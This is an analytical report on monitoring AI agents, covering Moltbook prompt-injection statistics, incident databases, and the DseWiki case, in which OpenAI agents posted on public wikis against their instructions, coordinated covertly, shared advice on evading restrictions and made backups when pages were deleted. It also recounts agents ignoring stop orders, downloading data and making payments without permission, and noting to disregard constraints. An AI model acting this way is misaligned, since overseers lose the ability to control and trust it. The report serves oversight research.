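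Following a link is also fairly ordinary for an agent, and many owners would allow it. Zenity argues that the same method could have delivered something far worse. That may be true, but an agent that opens a web page won't necessarily hand over a password, and the test didn't measure whether any would.

In Zenity's preparatory trials, its own agents, running models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude, largely ignored posts that looked like simple prompt injections. The posts that drew responses read like normal discussion. Pattern-based rates may therefore mainly count attempts that current models ignore, and miss those that work. If so, a falling injection rate could mean that attackers have learned to write more natural posts.

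A monitor could repeat a harmless test of this kind every few months, using the same sort of link, and report the number of responses next to the number of suspicious posts. The monitor would need Moltbook's permission and an ethics review, since the agents belong to people who haven't agreed to take part.

### Do agents correct each other?

Manik and Wang report that posts with action-inducing language attract more replies warning against unsafe behaviour than other posts do. They interpret this as agents regulating one another without human oversight.

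The evidence for this is thin, partly because it depends on the 18.4% of posts flagged using a word list. The list includes "do", "use", "run" and "should", and one match is enough to flag a post, so even a recipe would be flagged. A rule this broad should flag far more than 18.4% of posts, so the code may use a narrower list than the paper describes. Gautam and colleagues nevertheless cite the finding as being about posts "classified as potentially risky".

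Manik and Wang also identify warnings by keywords such as "unsafe" and "risky". A post about computer security is likely to contain "run" or "use", and the replies are likely to contain "risky" even when they agree with it. This could produce the pattern even if no agent corrected another. Manik and Wang call the difference significant but describe no statistical test, and in their data more replies endorse a post than warn about it.

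Zhang and colleagues looked at replies to attack posts, which is closer to what matters. They class 7.5% of the replies as defensive, 4.9% as compliant and 17.0% as philosophical, meaning that the agent treated the attack as an interesting topic. Some agents do object, then, but more than nine replies in ten don't. (A reply that sounds compliant doesn't show that the agent did anything, either.)

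Votes offer little protection against harmful content. Jiang and colleagues saw consistent downvotes on posts that openly asked for unsafe actions, but their data comes from a period when outsiders could alter the database. In the later Passau data, the ten authors with the most content labelled harmful received 368 upvotes for every downvote, while the average author received 189. This suggests that agents hardly ever downvote harmful content, but it doesn't show that they reward it, because the labels are doubtful and downvotes are rare for everyone.

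Zhang and colleagues also report that attack posts score six times as high as normal ones, averaging 309 points against 51. The data don't support that claim, because four posts with between 585,886 and 730,718 points each account for at least 56% of all the points in the attack group, and their scores are among the inflated early ones that can't be real. Without those four posts, the attack average would be at most 136, and possibly far lower.

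Warnings might still help in some cases, but an agent can act on a post as soon as it appears in the feed, before anyone has replied. Researchers could test whether warnings help by publishing pairs of similar posts, each with a harmless link, adding a warning under one post in each pair and comparing visits to the links. Until someone does, a monitor shouldn't count warning replies as evidence that agents are safe.

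## What does regular reporting add to a single study?

A single study can show how common something was on Moltbook in the weeks it covered, but not whether those weeks were typical. Publishing the same figures at regular intervals provides a baseline, a trend and dates for sudden changes. It also creates a record of things before anyone knows they matter. A daily count of suspicious posts would reveal a doubling almost immediately, but confirming a 10% rise could take months. Changes in the monitor's methods can also look like changes in agents' behavior.

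### What has the Moltbook series shown so far?

The Moltbook Observatory gives each post a sentiment score from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive). Gautam and colleagues report that the daily average moved between −0.04 and +0.46 in the first two weeks, then stayed between +0.13 and +0.21 from late February onwards. Over the full 78 days, the trend line fell by about 0.007, a negligible amount.

Someone comparing two days in the first fortnight could have reported that agents were becoming much happier or much gloomier. The report would have been accurate for those two days, but only the later weeks show how unusual the swings were. Given that baseline, a daily average of 0.30 would now be worth investigating.

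Regular reporting also makes a crude measure more useful, because a constant error doesn't affect the changes between reports. If the software scores every post 0.05 too high, it still measures a fall of 0.1 correctly. But on Moltbook, the error may have changed in February along with the amount of crypto slang.

The biggest break in the series came on 9 February, when the number of posts reached 18 times the March and April median. The cause can't be identified from the series alone. Gautam and colleagues write that the spike followed publicity about the platform, but a sample of that day's posts would have pointed to the crypto token flood.

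The team judged from the chart that Meta's purchase on 10 March caused no break. That method would have revealed a collapse but not a modest decline. Daily volume after the February spike ranged from about 12,000 to 35,000 posts, which suggests a standard deviation of around 5,000. Between the two weeks before the purchase and the two weeks after, a drop of less than about 4,000 posts a day, or a fifth of the median, could easily be chance. Moltbook had also rewritten its heartbeat file around 1 March, so the weeks before the purchase weren't a clean baseline.

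Even this rough comparison was possible only because the collector was already running when the sale became news. Nobody can start recording early for an event they don't expect, so a monitor should store the full text of posts and not just the statistics that seem interesting at the time. For example, the Observatory's table of hourly word counts is meant to include every word, but it has only about 200,000 rows, or about 107 different words per hour over 78 days. Hundreds of posts an hour must contain many more than that, so the table may be missing a rare term that later turns out to matter. A researcher can still find that term in the stored posts.

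### How small a change could a monitor detect?

Suppose a monitor counts posts that match its patterns for prompt injection. On a day with the median 20,421 posts, a rate of 0.35% gives about 71 flagged posts. The archive's average is higher, at 119 flagged posts a day, because February was so busy. If flagged posts appeared independently, the daily count would follow a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its average. The square root of 71 is about 8.4, so counts between 63 and 79 would be ordinary.

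If the true rate doubled, the count would rise by 71, which is more than eight standard deviations, so one day of data would be enough to detect the change.

A 10% rise adds about seven posts a day, which is less than the daily standard deviation of 8.4. Over *n* days, the extra posts add up to 7.1 × *n*, while the standard deviation of the total grows only to 8.4 × √*n*, so the rise amounts to about 0.85 × √*n* standard deviations. If the monitor raises an alarm at three standard deviations, a common rule, it needs about 13 days to detect the rise.

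That calculation assumes the monitor already knows the normal rate precisely. A new monitor that has to compare equally long periods before and after the rise began would need almost four weeks of data from each, roughly doubling the wait compared with a monitor that has a long baseline.

Flagged posts aren't independent. The 9,247 in the archive came from 1,746 accounts, an average of 5.3 each. If each account published 5.3 flagged posts, all on the same day, the standard deviation would grow by a factor of √5.3, to about 19. A doubling would still show within a day, but a 10% rise would take 67 days to reach three standard deviations. By October, Moltbook had fallen to about 10,000 posts a day, and at that volume the same rise would take about four and a half months.

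The real spread is probably larger than 19, because some accounts post far more than others. On 31 January, two accounts published 1,884 injections, more than 26 ordinary days' worth of flags. The spread could be smaller than 19 if accounts distribute their posts over many days.

Counting accounts instead of posts reduces this problem. If the monitor counts each account once, on the day it is first flagged, the archive gives about 22 accounts a day. If the accounts were independent, the daily count would have a standard deviation of 4.7, and a 10% rise would take 40 days to confirm. Grouping the accounts by the X handle that claimed them would be better still.

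After a few months, a monitor doesn't need these formulas because, unlike a one-week study, it can measure how much the count normally varies from day to day.

### How often would it raise a false alarm?

A monitor that tracks many measures will regularly find one that looks alarming by chance. Suppose it tracks 20 independent measures and raises an alarm whenever one falls outside the range that contains 95% of normal days. The chance of at least one false alarm on a normal day is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

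Raising the threshold to three standard deviations cuts the share of days with a false alarm to about 5%, or around 19 days a year, if the measures follow a bell curve. If the monitor also checked the volume of each of the 6,730 submolts in the archive, it would get about 18 more false alarms every day. The rate would be even higher for small submolts, because one busy account can multiply their normal volume.

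The best remedy is to choose a few headline measures in advance and treat changes in the others as a reason to look more closely. The monitor could also wait for a second unusual day before announcing anything, but this would delay the warning about a real flood of spam.

Single studies have the same problem, but it is harder to see. A researcher who examines 20 measures and writes about the one that changed has also had 20 chances to find a random change, and readers may never learn about the other 19 measures.

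### What breaks a series?

These calculations only work if the method of measurement stays the same. Four kinds of change are likely on Moltbook.

| What changes | How the chart could mislead | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| API limits | A lower limit makes agents seem quieter | Publish coverage beside each count, and always collect the full threads of a small random sample of posts |
| The classifier | A stricter one makes attacks seem to fall | Run the old and new versions together, then relabel stored posts |
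| Verification rules | A harder check looks like a loss of interest | Report accounts verified before and after the change separately |
| The models behind the accounts | A new writing style triggers more or fewer flags | Mark major model releases on the chart, and test the classifier on posts that old and new models write from the same prompts |

The monitor should keep a dated public log of changes, including its own outages. The dates of model changes are the hardest to establish, because owners can switch models at any time and very few profiles name the model.

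Running the old and new classifiers together for a while lets the monitor join the two series. If the old one flags 2,130 posts in a month and the new one flags 1,490, the monitor can multiply its earlier figures by 0.7. This assumes that the ratio was the same in the past, which is unlikely if attackers have changed their wording. Relabelling the stored posts with the new classifier is therefore safer, and lets the monitor also search old data for newly discovered kinds of attack.

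The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has had to deal with a break like this in its database of AI incidents, which is based on news reports. OECD's *Event Registry data* describes the classifier used before November 2024, a small language model trained on 766 examples of incidents and 996 similar examples that weren't incidents. It counted events that "might or might not" lead to harm. (Its published precision of 89% comes from a test set in which 72% of the examples were incidents, so it is a poor guide to how the model performed on ordinary news.)

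The replacement uses OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to remove irrelevant events and the larger GPT-4o to label the rest, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. An "incident" now requires actual harm, while a "hazard" is an event that could plausibly lead to harm. The classifier and the definition changed together, so a jump in the chart at that point could come from either. The OECD has rightly chosen to relabel the older entries with the new method. Until that work is complete, a trend that crosses November 2024 is weak evidence of a real change. Other monitors that depend on a commercial model will face the same problem whenever the company retires it.

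### Is misbehaviour by AI agents increasing?

The Loss of Control Observatory is the closest existing example of a regular public count of agent misbehaviour. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London runs it with funding from the UK government's AI Security Institute. The Observatory searches X for posts in which people share evidence that an AI system deceived them or acted against their instructions.

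The program described in *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) collects posts that mention AI, contain a word suggesting deception or shock, and include either an image or a link to a shared chat. Between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026 it collected 3,391,950 posts. A cheap language model discarded almost 95% of them, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored the remaining 183,420 from 0 to 9 for the strength of the evidence. Of these, 895 scored at least 5, and merging posts about the same event left 698 incidents.

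In one of them, an OpenClaw agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its owner kept telling it to stop. In the only incident to score 8, an agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a blog post attacking him.

The number of incidents rose by a factor of 4.9, from 65 in the first 32 days to 319 in the last 32. Posts that passed the first filter rose by a factor of only 1.7, and posts expressing a negative reaction to AI by 1.3. The team checked the scoring on 52 posts, and Claude agreed with the human consensus slightly better than the two human reviewers agreed with each other. The same model scored the whole period, so a change of classifier can't explain the rise.

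Still, 516 of the 698 incidents scored exactly 5, the minimum for inclusion, so slightly better screenshots could have raised many more cases to that score.

More use of AI agents could also account for much of the rise. Dividing the 4.9-fold rise by the 1.7-fold growth in reports leaves an increase of about 2.9 times. OpenClaw appeared and became famous during these months, and several companies released new coding agents, so the use of agents could easily have tripled. Shaffer Shane and colleagues list better models, wider use, different reporting habits and changes in the models' behaviour as possible causes. Their statistical tests rule out chance but can't separate these causes, and they say that their method can't count the interactions in which an AI system could have misbehaved but didn't.

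In late August the Observatory published new figures, which the press reported as a surge. The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) compared July with June, and its *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) reported a record. Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026) gives the exact monthly counts, which look much less dramatic beside the figures from the original paper.

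| Period | Incidents | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| 12 October – 12 November 2025 | 65 | 2.0 |
| 9 February – 12 March 2026 | 319 | 10.0 |
| June 2026 | 158 | 5.3 |
| July 2026 | 306 | 9.9 |
| 30 days to 7 August 2026 | about 339 | 11.3 |

July was no worse than late winter. The "record" probably refers to the last row, which comes from DoNews' *英国AI失控事件激增* (2026), a weak source because it is a machine-written brief. Even if that figure is right, it is only 13% above the earlier peak, and chance could produce that difference.

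If the method stayed the same, the rate rose fivefold over the winter, fell by about half by June, and then returned to its level before the drop. People may have lost interest in posting about their agents in the spring, or the agents may have behaved better for a while. Either way, "nearly double in a month" is true but misleading.

It is also unclear when the running total starts. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026) reports more than 1,600 incidents "so far in 2026", while DoNews gives a cumulative total of 1,664 without a start date. The Observatory's data goes back to October 2025, so a total for the whole period could exceed one for 2026 alone by hundreds of incidents.

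### Do other incident monitors show the same trend?

The other monitors can't confirm the Loss of Control Observatory's trend because they count different things. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* grew from about 17,629 entries in mid-September 2026 to about 19,290 by 22 November, or about 24 a day, though some of the added entries may be for older events. The AI Incident Database, which volunteers build from media reports, is far smaller. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) counts 148 new incidents from May to July, or fewer than two a day.

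The OECD's total is high partly because it counts warnings about AI as hazards. Eight of the 17 newest entries in mid-September were hazards, and most of those described someone expressing concern about AI. Two hazard entries covered what appears to be the same call by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down AI development.

OECD's *Security and Autonomy Risks Emerge on AI-Only Social Network Moltbook* classes Moltbook as a hazard with no reported incidents, but its *Autonomous AI Agents on Moltbook Cause Security and Social Harms* classes the site as an incident and lists scams, security breaches and unauthorised control of devices. A language model assigns these labels from news articles, so the label can depend on which articles the model is given.

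Monitors also report on each other. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) records all of the Loss of Control Observatory's July cases as a single incident. Adding the two monitors' totals would therefore count some events twice, and comparing the totals would give that one OECD entry the same weight as a single Observatory case, such as a deleted inbox.

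Even the direction of the trend depends on whether one looks at the number of incidents or their share of AI news. Booth (2026) reported in TIME that incidents in the AI Incident Database rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the 2024 total. But the OECD says that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Both could be true, since coverage of AI has grown. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage, so a theme can appear to decline while the number of cases rises.

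A Moltbook monitor would have a big advantage over all three, because it can also count the posts in which nothing went wrong. If injections doubled because the number of posts doubled, the monitor could report that the same day. The Loss of Control Observatory can't adjust its counts for the number of conversations AI systems had, because only the AI companies know that number.

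## What happens where no monitor is looking?

In May and June 2026, AI agents from OpenAI left about 17,000 messages on DseWiki, a little-used German wiki for programmers. A monitor of Moltbook would have recorded none of them. Two outside researchers found the messages in late August by searching the open web. OpenAI officials had reportedly known for weeks, but the company acknowledged the case only after Reuters reported it. The episode is a strong argument for open public records, and it somewhat weakens the case for spending a lot of money on monitoring agent-only platforms.

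### What did the researchers find?

The agents were doing timed research tasks and were allowed to read the web but not to write on it, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*. They first tried to edit a group of German-language wikis on 11 May and first succeeded on 24 May, according to the technology site tbreak, which takes its dates from the researchers' report. In June they began addressing one another, and activity rose sharply. They shared answers to their tasks and advice on evading OpenAI's restrictions. When the wiki's moderator started deleting their pages that month, they created backups.

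Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a former quantitative trader, found the pages while looking for agents acting without permission. They showed their report to Reuters in advance, and they and Reuters both published on 4 September. *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Seetharaman and Satter) lists the traces that pointed to OpenAI. About half of the users had names that suggested a link to the company, such as "OpenAIResearcher". Public server logs indicated that much of the activity came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service OpenAI sometimes uses. OpenAI employees also visited the site repeatedly after the episode.

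None of these traces is proof on its own. Anyone can choose "OpenAIResearcher" as a username or rent a server from Azure. The staff visits are stronger evidence, because OpenAI had little other reason to study an obscure German wiki. Outsiders couldn't fully check the log evidence because the researchers redacted the logs they released to protect exposed IP addresses, as ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* explains. OpenAI's acknowledgement on 5 September settled the question for DseWiki.

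Press reports give different but compatible message counts. Reuters reported "more than 15,000" edits on DseWiki. According to eSecurity Planet, the researchers counted roughly 17,000 suspected agent edits there and approximately 18,000 posts across all the sites they examined. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) places all 18,000 on DseWiki, but that figure is probably the total for all sites. It also reports 3,700 distinct self-given names over six weeks, or fewer than five messages per name on average. The number of agents could be higher or lower than 3,700, because one agent could use several names and several agents could choose the same one.

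The wiki's moderator was deleting pages in June, perhaps taking them for ordinary spam, and OpenAI officials knew before the researchers published, but none of them told the public. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*, is therefore not quite right that nobody noticed until late August.

The incident databases recorded the case with varying accuracy. The OECD's monitor has at least two entries for it, both dated 4 September and both with AI-written summaries. *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) gives May 2023 as the start of the activity, while *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) places the activity in spring 2024. Someone who charted these entries by the dates in their summaries would get two incidents, each in the wrong year. The AI Incident Database's page *DSEWiki*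 lists a single incident with the correct date, 24 May 2026.

### What had OpenAI told the public?

OpenAI had already published details of a July incident in which another group of its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, but it had published nothing about DseWiki. Seetharaman and Satter's sources said that officials kept the wiki case quiet while they dealt with the fallout from the Hugging Face break-in. Other sources said that some people at OpenAI, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI said the claim about its lawyers was false.

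OpenAI explained that the wiki case was "similar to the ones we'd shared", according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. SiliconANGLE reports that the earlier disclosures were research on OpenAI's internal coding agents and safety notes for its GPT-5.6 model. OpenAI also conceded that its disclosure practices "need to expand", according to Calcalist, and said it was "past time" to define standards for sharing incidents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*.

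*OpenAI's AI agents hijacked a German wiki* (Nolan, 2026) points out that the statement left out what OpenAI had known and when. The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received an incident report from the company, but wouldn't say when it arrived. No US law required OpenAI to make the case public.

Measuring how common the behaviour is requires counting repeated cases, so they shouldn't be left out for resembling earlier ones. Leaving them out might make sense in a scientific paper, where a second example of a known effect often adds little.

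### How did volunteers find more sites?

Within hours of the Reuters article, the German AI researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Möller gave the published data to his own AI agent and told it to search for the same odd names and phrases elsewhere. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* describes his work with Swarmchasers, a group of volunteers who have traced likely agent activity to at least 14 sites. Most finds consisted of only a handful of posts, and much of the activity had no independent confirmation. For most of the new sites, the volunteers could read the posts but couldn't tell which company, if any, was running the agents.

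Other investigators got different totals. Satter and Seetharaman reviewed six sets of findings in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI counted 18 previously undisclosed sites, Von Arx's group counted 23, and the software developer Kenneth DeGraff found at least 10. Reuters couldn't verify every claim, but all the investigators it spoke to agreed there were more than 10.

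Some of these sites had very little activity. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reports close to 30 edits between May and July on a chemistry wiki that a high school teacher had built. Text-sharing sites held more than 100 messages, including some in which agents worked together on a question about cancer statistics in Iowa.

The basic method is to take a distinctive username or piece of text from DseWiki, search for it on other sites and check whether any match dates from around the same time. A long, rare string on two sites in the same week is good evidence that the same group of agents used both. A shared topic is much weaker evidence, because two companies could test their agents on the same question about Iowa, and the agents would then leave similar messages.

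Publishing the names and phrases also made later matches less reliable, because anyone has been able to copy them since 4 September. A match is useful only if the site's own records show that it is older than the report.

The bigger weakness is that this search finds only agents that resemble those already known. It would miss a group with different names and tasks, even if that group had left far more messages. The counts of 14, 18 and 23 sites therefore can't be used to estimate how many other groups there are.

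Comparing two teams' lists could at least suggest how many sites used by the known group neither team has found. Ecologists use this method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark and release the first catch, then count the marked fish in the second. If one team finds *a* sites, another finds *b*, and *m* sites are on both lists, the estimated total is *a* × *b* / *m*. Lists of 18 and 23 sites with 12 in common would suggest a total of about 35.

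However, the method requires independent searches, and these teams all had access to the same DseWiki data. Sites with an obvious match would appear on every team's list, which would make the overlap too large and the estimate too low. Von Arx's total may also include sites that other people found first. "We have no idea how much is out there," she told Reuters.

OpenAI was well placed to find out. SiliconANGLE reports that the company was still notifying parties its models had affected, but Helmut Leitner, who hosts DseWiki and five of the other affected wikis, told Reuters that OpenAI hadn't contacted him.

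### Have OpenAI's own disclosures filled the gap?

On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for disclosing misalignment, its term for models acting against their developers' intentions. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came with six reports on behaviour OpenAI had observed in the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, also describe a new process for reporting safety issues internally. Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, notes that the framework is voluntary, so OpenAI can still keep cases to itself.

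Two of the six reports involve agents communicating without permission. In one, they used an internal software store as a message board. In the other, they shared files through public websites although their instructions limited them to files on their own machines.

By 16 October OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 cases, dating from January to 6 October. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that most happened in May or June and that OpenAI discovered or disclosed them only months later. In one of the two cases that OpenAI marked "critical" in its October update, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission.

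These reports are better evidence about individual cases than outsiders could collect, because OpenAI knows what it told the agents to do and can read the reasoning they wrote down as they worked.

The 19 cases are much less useful as statistics. One case is a single unauthorised payment from somebody else's cryptocurrency wallet, while another covers 27 occasions when a model left itself notes to disregard its normal constraints. By that standard, all 17,000 edits on DseWiki might count as one case. Nobody can calculate a rate from the cases, either, without knowing how many test runs OpenAI checked.

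The cluster in May and June could be a real rise in misbehaviour, or it could reflect where OpenAI looked hardest after the Hugging Face breach. The delay in finding cases also distorts the trend. All four cases added in October happened in June, and OpenAI learned of three of them only in August or September. If two or three months is a normal delay, many cases from August and September would still have been missing in mid-October, so a chart would show misbehaviour falling even if it hadn't changed.

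### What is out of a platform monitor's reach?

A monitor of Moltbook sees agents whose owners sent them to post on a public site, but the agents on DseWiki weren't supposed to post anywhere. Figures from Moltbook therefore suffer from selection bias, meaning that the agents a monitor can observe differ systematically from those it can't. Collecting a larger share of Moltbook's posts doesn't reduce this bias.

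Suppose a million agents are running, 30,000 of them post on Moltbook, and 1% of those 30,000 (300 agents) do something harmful. If the rate among the other 970,000 is 0.1%, the overall rate is about 0.13%. If it is 5%, the overall rate is about 4.9%. A perfect monitor of Moltbook would report 1% in both cases.

The number of messages doesn't measure their importance. DseWiki's edits in total are fewer than the messages on Moltbook on a median day in March and April.

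Some conversations on Moltbook itself are hidden. The 4,060 private conversations that Wiz found were visible only because of a security hole. Gizmodo reported in the site's first days that agents wanted some privacy, and agents there have discussed private languages. A monitor can see the public proposals but not any conversation that has moved elsewhere.

Companies' internal systems are even harder to observe. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had coordinated on a message board they made from one of OpenAI's file-sharing services. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*) could study the agents' behaviour because OpenAI let them work on its premises for a total of six days. Only embedded outside assessors get this kind of access.

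On unknown public sites, the data is open but nobody is reading it. Agents sometimes leave traces where people wouldn't expect a conversation. Nolan describes a public statistics page at Vanderbilt University that showed agents requesting a single campus address tens of thousands of times. Traces can also disappear. DseWiki's moderator, as a conscientious moderator would, had deleted much of the agents' activity before the researchers arrived.

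### Is watching agent-only platforms still worth it?

The best argument for public monitoring is that this discovery depended on open records. Two people with no access to OpenAI's systems used a wiki's pages and server logs to expose something the company hadn't disclosed. Because they published their data, strangers could extend the search within hours.

Anyone with the list of 3,700 names could also search an archive of Moltbook for them. Finding none would be some evidence that this group of agents hadn't spread to Moltbook.

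The argument against public monitoring is that months of watching Moltbook revealed nothing about DseWiki. Researchers copied millions of posts, yet some of the year's clearest evidence of agents working together against their developer's wishes was on a site that none of them monitored. The newsletter Import AI (2026) predicts that more capable agents will increasingly create their own communication systems. If it is right, agent-only platforms will become an even poorer guide to what agents do elsewhere.

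Searching the open web may work less well than it appears to in hindsight, though. Searches that find nothing rarely make the news, so their usual success rate is unknown. Von Arx and Byrd were also lucky that so many of the agents used names that pointed to OpenAI.

Such searches may find less in future. OpenAI says it has blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation, which should make another DseWiki less likely. But if its test agents coordinate again, they will probably do so inside the company's own systems, where they would leave no public traces.

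The critics are right that new money should go to monitoring small wikis and text-sharing sites, which have had hardly any systematic attention. Watching Moltbook costs little, so there is little reason to stop, but another Moltbook monitor would add very little. A team could check a random sample of the smaller sites every month and publish the full list, including the sites where it found nothing. That would give the first estimate of how common this kind of activity is, which a list of discoveries can't provide.

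## What did monitoring human social media teach?

Researchers and journalists have been measuring activity on Facebook, Twitter and Reddit for well over a decade, and they have run into most of the problems that anyone monitoring AI agents will face. They argued about which posts were popular because they were measuring different things. They lost access to data partway through long projects, and they published papers based on a dataset that left out half of Facebook's American users. Many relied on a bot detector that classed some Nobel laureates as bots.

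### What was popular on Facebook?

In 2020 the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose began tweeting a daily list of Facebook's top ten posts. His data came from CrowdTangle, a tool that counts likes, comments and shares on public posts. Facebook had bought CrowdTangle in 2016 and encouraged news organisations to use it. Roose's lists showed conservative commentators far ahead of mainstream outlets. Nieman Lab reproduces the list for 13 July 2021, in which Ben Shapiro holds four of the ten places.

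Facebook objected that engagement doesn't measure reach, the number of people who see a post. Schultz, a Facebook vice-president, also pointed out in *What Do People Actually See on Facebook in the US?* (2020) that Roose ranked only posts with links to other websites. When Schultz counted all posts by US Pages (the public profiles of businesses, media outlets and celebrities), Joe Biden entered the top ten for engagement and Shapiro dropped out. Ranking Pages by reach changed the results again. For 23–29 October 2020, Neowin lists The Dodo, which publishes animal videos, first, followed by the magician Rick Lax and the television host Steve Harvey.

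Giglietto and Marino (2026), in *Beyond the share button*, studied 130,448 widely shared links from 2017 to 2022 and found that sharing reliably predicts viewing. Their data leaves out links that few people shared, so the relationship may be weaker for ordinary posts. Schultz was right that likes aren't views, but his claim that "Engagement does not predict reach" goes too far.

Several Facebook executives proposed adding reach to CrowdTangle, which could have settled much of the argument. CrowdTangle's chief executive, Brandon Silverman, replied that his team had tested the idea and that false and misleading stories also rose to the top of lists ranked by reach. According to Nieman Lab, he wrote, "Reach leaderboard isn't a total win from a comms point of view."

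In August 2021 Facebook began publishing its own figures. *Introducing the Widely Viewed Content Report* (Stepanov, 2021) promised a quarterly ranking of the domains, links, Pages and posts seen by the most people in the US. The top link in the first edition belonged to a site that charges people to spend time with former Green Bay Packers players. The link had 87.2 million views, according to IDDP's *How an Obscure Green Bay Packers Site Became the Biggest Thing*.

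Two days later, the New York Times revealed that Facebook had prepared a report for the previous quarter and shelved it. The top link in the shelved report, seen by nearly 54 million US users, was a Chicago Tribune article about a doctor who died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination. According to Michigan Public's *Facebook's Most Viewed Article In Early 2021 Raised Doubt About COVID Vaccine* (2021), a spokesman said the company had wanted to make fixes first, while the Times reported that executives feared the report would make Facebook look bad. If a company can look at each report before deciding whether to publish it, the series can mislead even when every number in it is accurate.

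How reach was measured also greatly affected the rankings. The Markup (2021) paid a national panel of Facebook users to share their feeds automatically, then ranked websites in two ways for July to September 2021.

| Website | Rank by people who saw it | Rank by times it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 1 | 1 |
| NPR | 5 | 3 |
| ABC News | 14 | 20 |
| Fox News | 50 | 16 |
| The Daily Wire | 144 | 9 |
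| The Western Journal | 209 | 13 |

Both columns are based on the same feeds. The Daily Wire, Shapiro's site, climbs 135 places because it reached fewer people but appeared in their feeds repeatedly. One panellist in New Mexico had articles from the right-wing site Newsmax in her feed 1,065 times in three months, and Facebook's method would have counted her once.

Neither measure is wrong. The number of viewers shows how widely a source spread, and the number of views shows how much of it people saw. Facebook chose the measure that made its platform look calmer than Roose's did.

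Even the reach rankings have changed. The *Widely Viewed Content Report* (2026) from Meta (called Facebook until late 2021) ranks the Page of the conservative commentator David J. Harris Jr. first for April to June, with 139.4 million viewers, and Fox News second. Posts with links account for 1.1% of views, down from almost 13% in the first report, so a daily top ten of link posts would now cover a tiny part of what people see. A monitor that keeps its definitions fixed also has to check whether they still cover most of the activity.

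Moltbook publishes votes and comments for each post but not how many agents have read it. That is a serious gap for security, because an agent can follow a malicious post without voting or replying. Knowing the number of readers wouldn't be enough either, because some agents may read the same post many times. Suppose 10,000 agents read one prompt injection once each, while 500 agents read another 40 times each, or 20,000 times in total, because it stays at the top of the feed they check on every heartbeat. Which injection fools more agents depends on how likely each reading is to succeed. If each reading independently has a 1% chance of fooling the agent, the first injection fools about 100 agents and the second about 165, which is 500 × (1 − 0.99⁴⁰). If the chance is 10%, the first fools about 1,000 and the second at most 500.

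The Markup's solution should be much easier to carry out on Moltbook than it was on Facebook. A monitor could run a few dozen agents and record every post the API returns to them, without recruiting people or handling anyone's private feed. This would show how often a typical agent is likely to see a given kind of post. Counting unique accounts would be less useful than on Facebook, where an account usually belongs to one person, because a single owner on Moltbook could add thousands of accounts overnight.

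### What did researchers lose when platforms cut off access?

In August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers at New York University's Ad Observatory. The project's volunteers had installed a browser extension that copied the political ads Facebook showed them, which let the researchers check the company's own ad archive. Facebook argued that the extension collected data without permission and threatened users' privacy. The researchers also lost access to CrowdTangle and the ad archive's API, which were unrelated to the extension. Researchers who rely on one company for several sources can lose all of them in one dispute.

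Until 2023, approved academics could download up to 10 million tweets a month for free. In February of that year, a few months after Elon Musk bought Twitter, the company announced that it would end free access. Its new $100-a-month plan allowed 10,000 tweets, a thousandth of the old academic quota, and plans for large customers reportedly started at $42,000 a month.

In May of the same year, Reddit cut off Pushshift, an archive that Jason Baumgartner had started in 2015. It held almost every public Reddit post and comment, and researchers could search or download them. Reddit later let approved moderators use it again, but not researchers in general. Copies of the older data kept circulating, so researchers could still study Reddit's past, but any series that needed new data stopped. The Reddit posts from 2008 that Di Ciocco and colleagues compared with Moltbook probably survive in usable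 form only because somebody archived them.

CrowdTangle closed on 14 August 2024, less than three months before a US presidential election. *Examining (Political) Content Consumption on Facebook Through Data Donation* (2024) reports that a Google Scholar search for "CrowdTangle" returned 2,740 results at about that time, a rough indication of how much research had used it. Meta replaced CrowdTangle with the Meta Content Library, which lets approved researchers search public posts inside a secure online environment.

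The Content Library improves on CrowdTangle in one respect by giving view counts for ordinary posts, the figure outsiders had wanted during the argument over Roose's lists. But for-profit news organisations couldn't apply for access, so Roose couldn't have used it to continue his lists.

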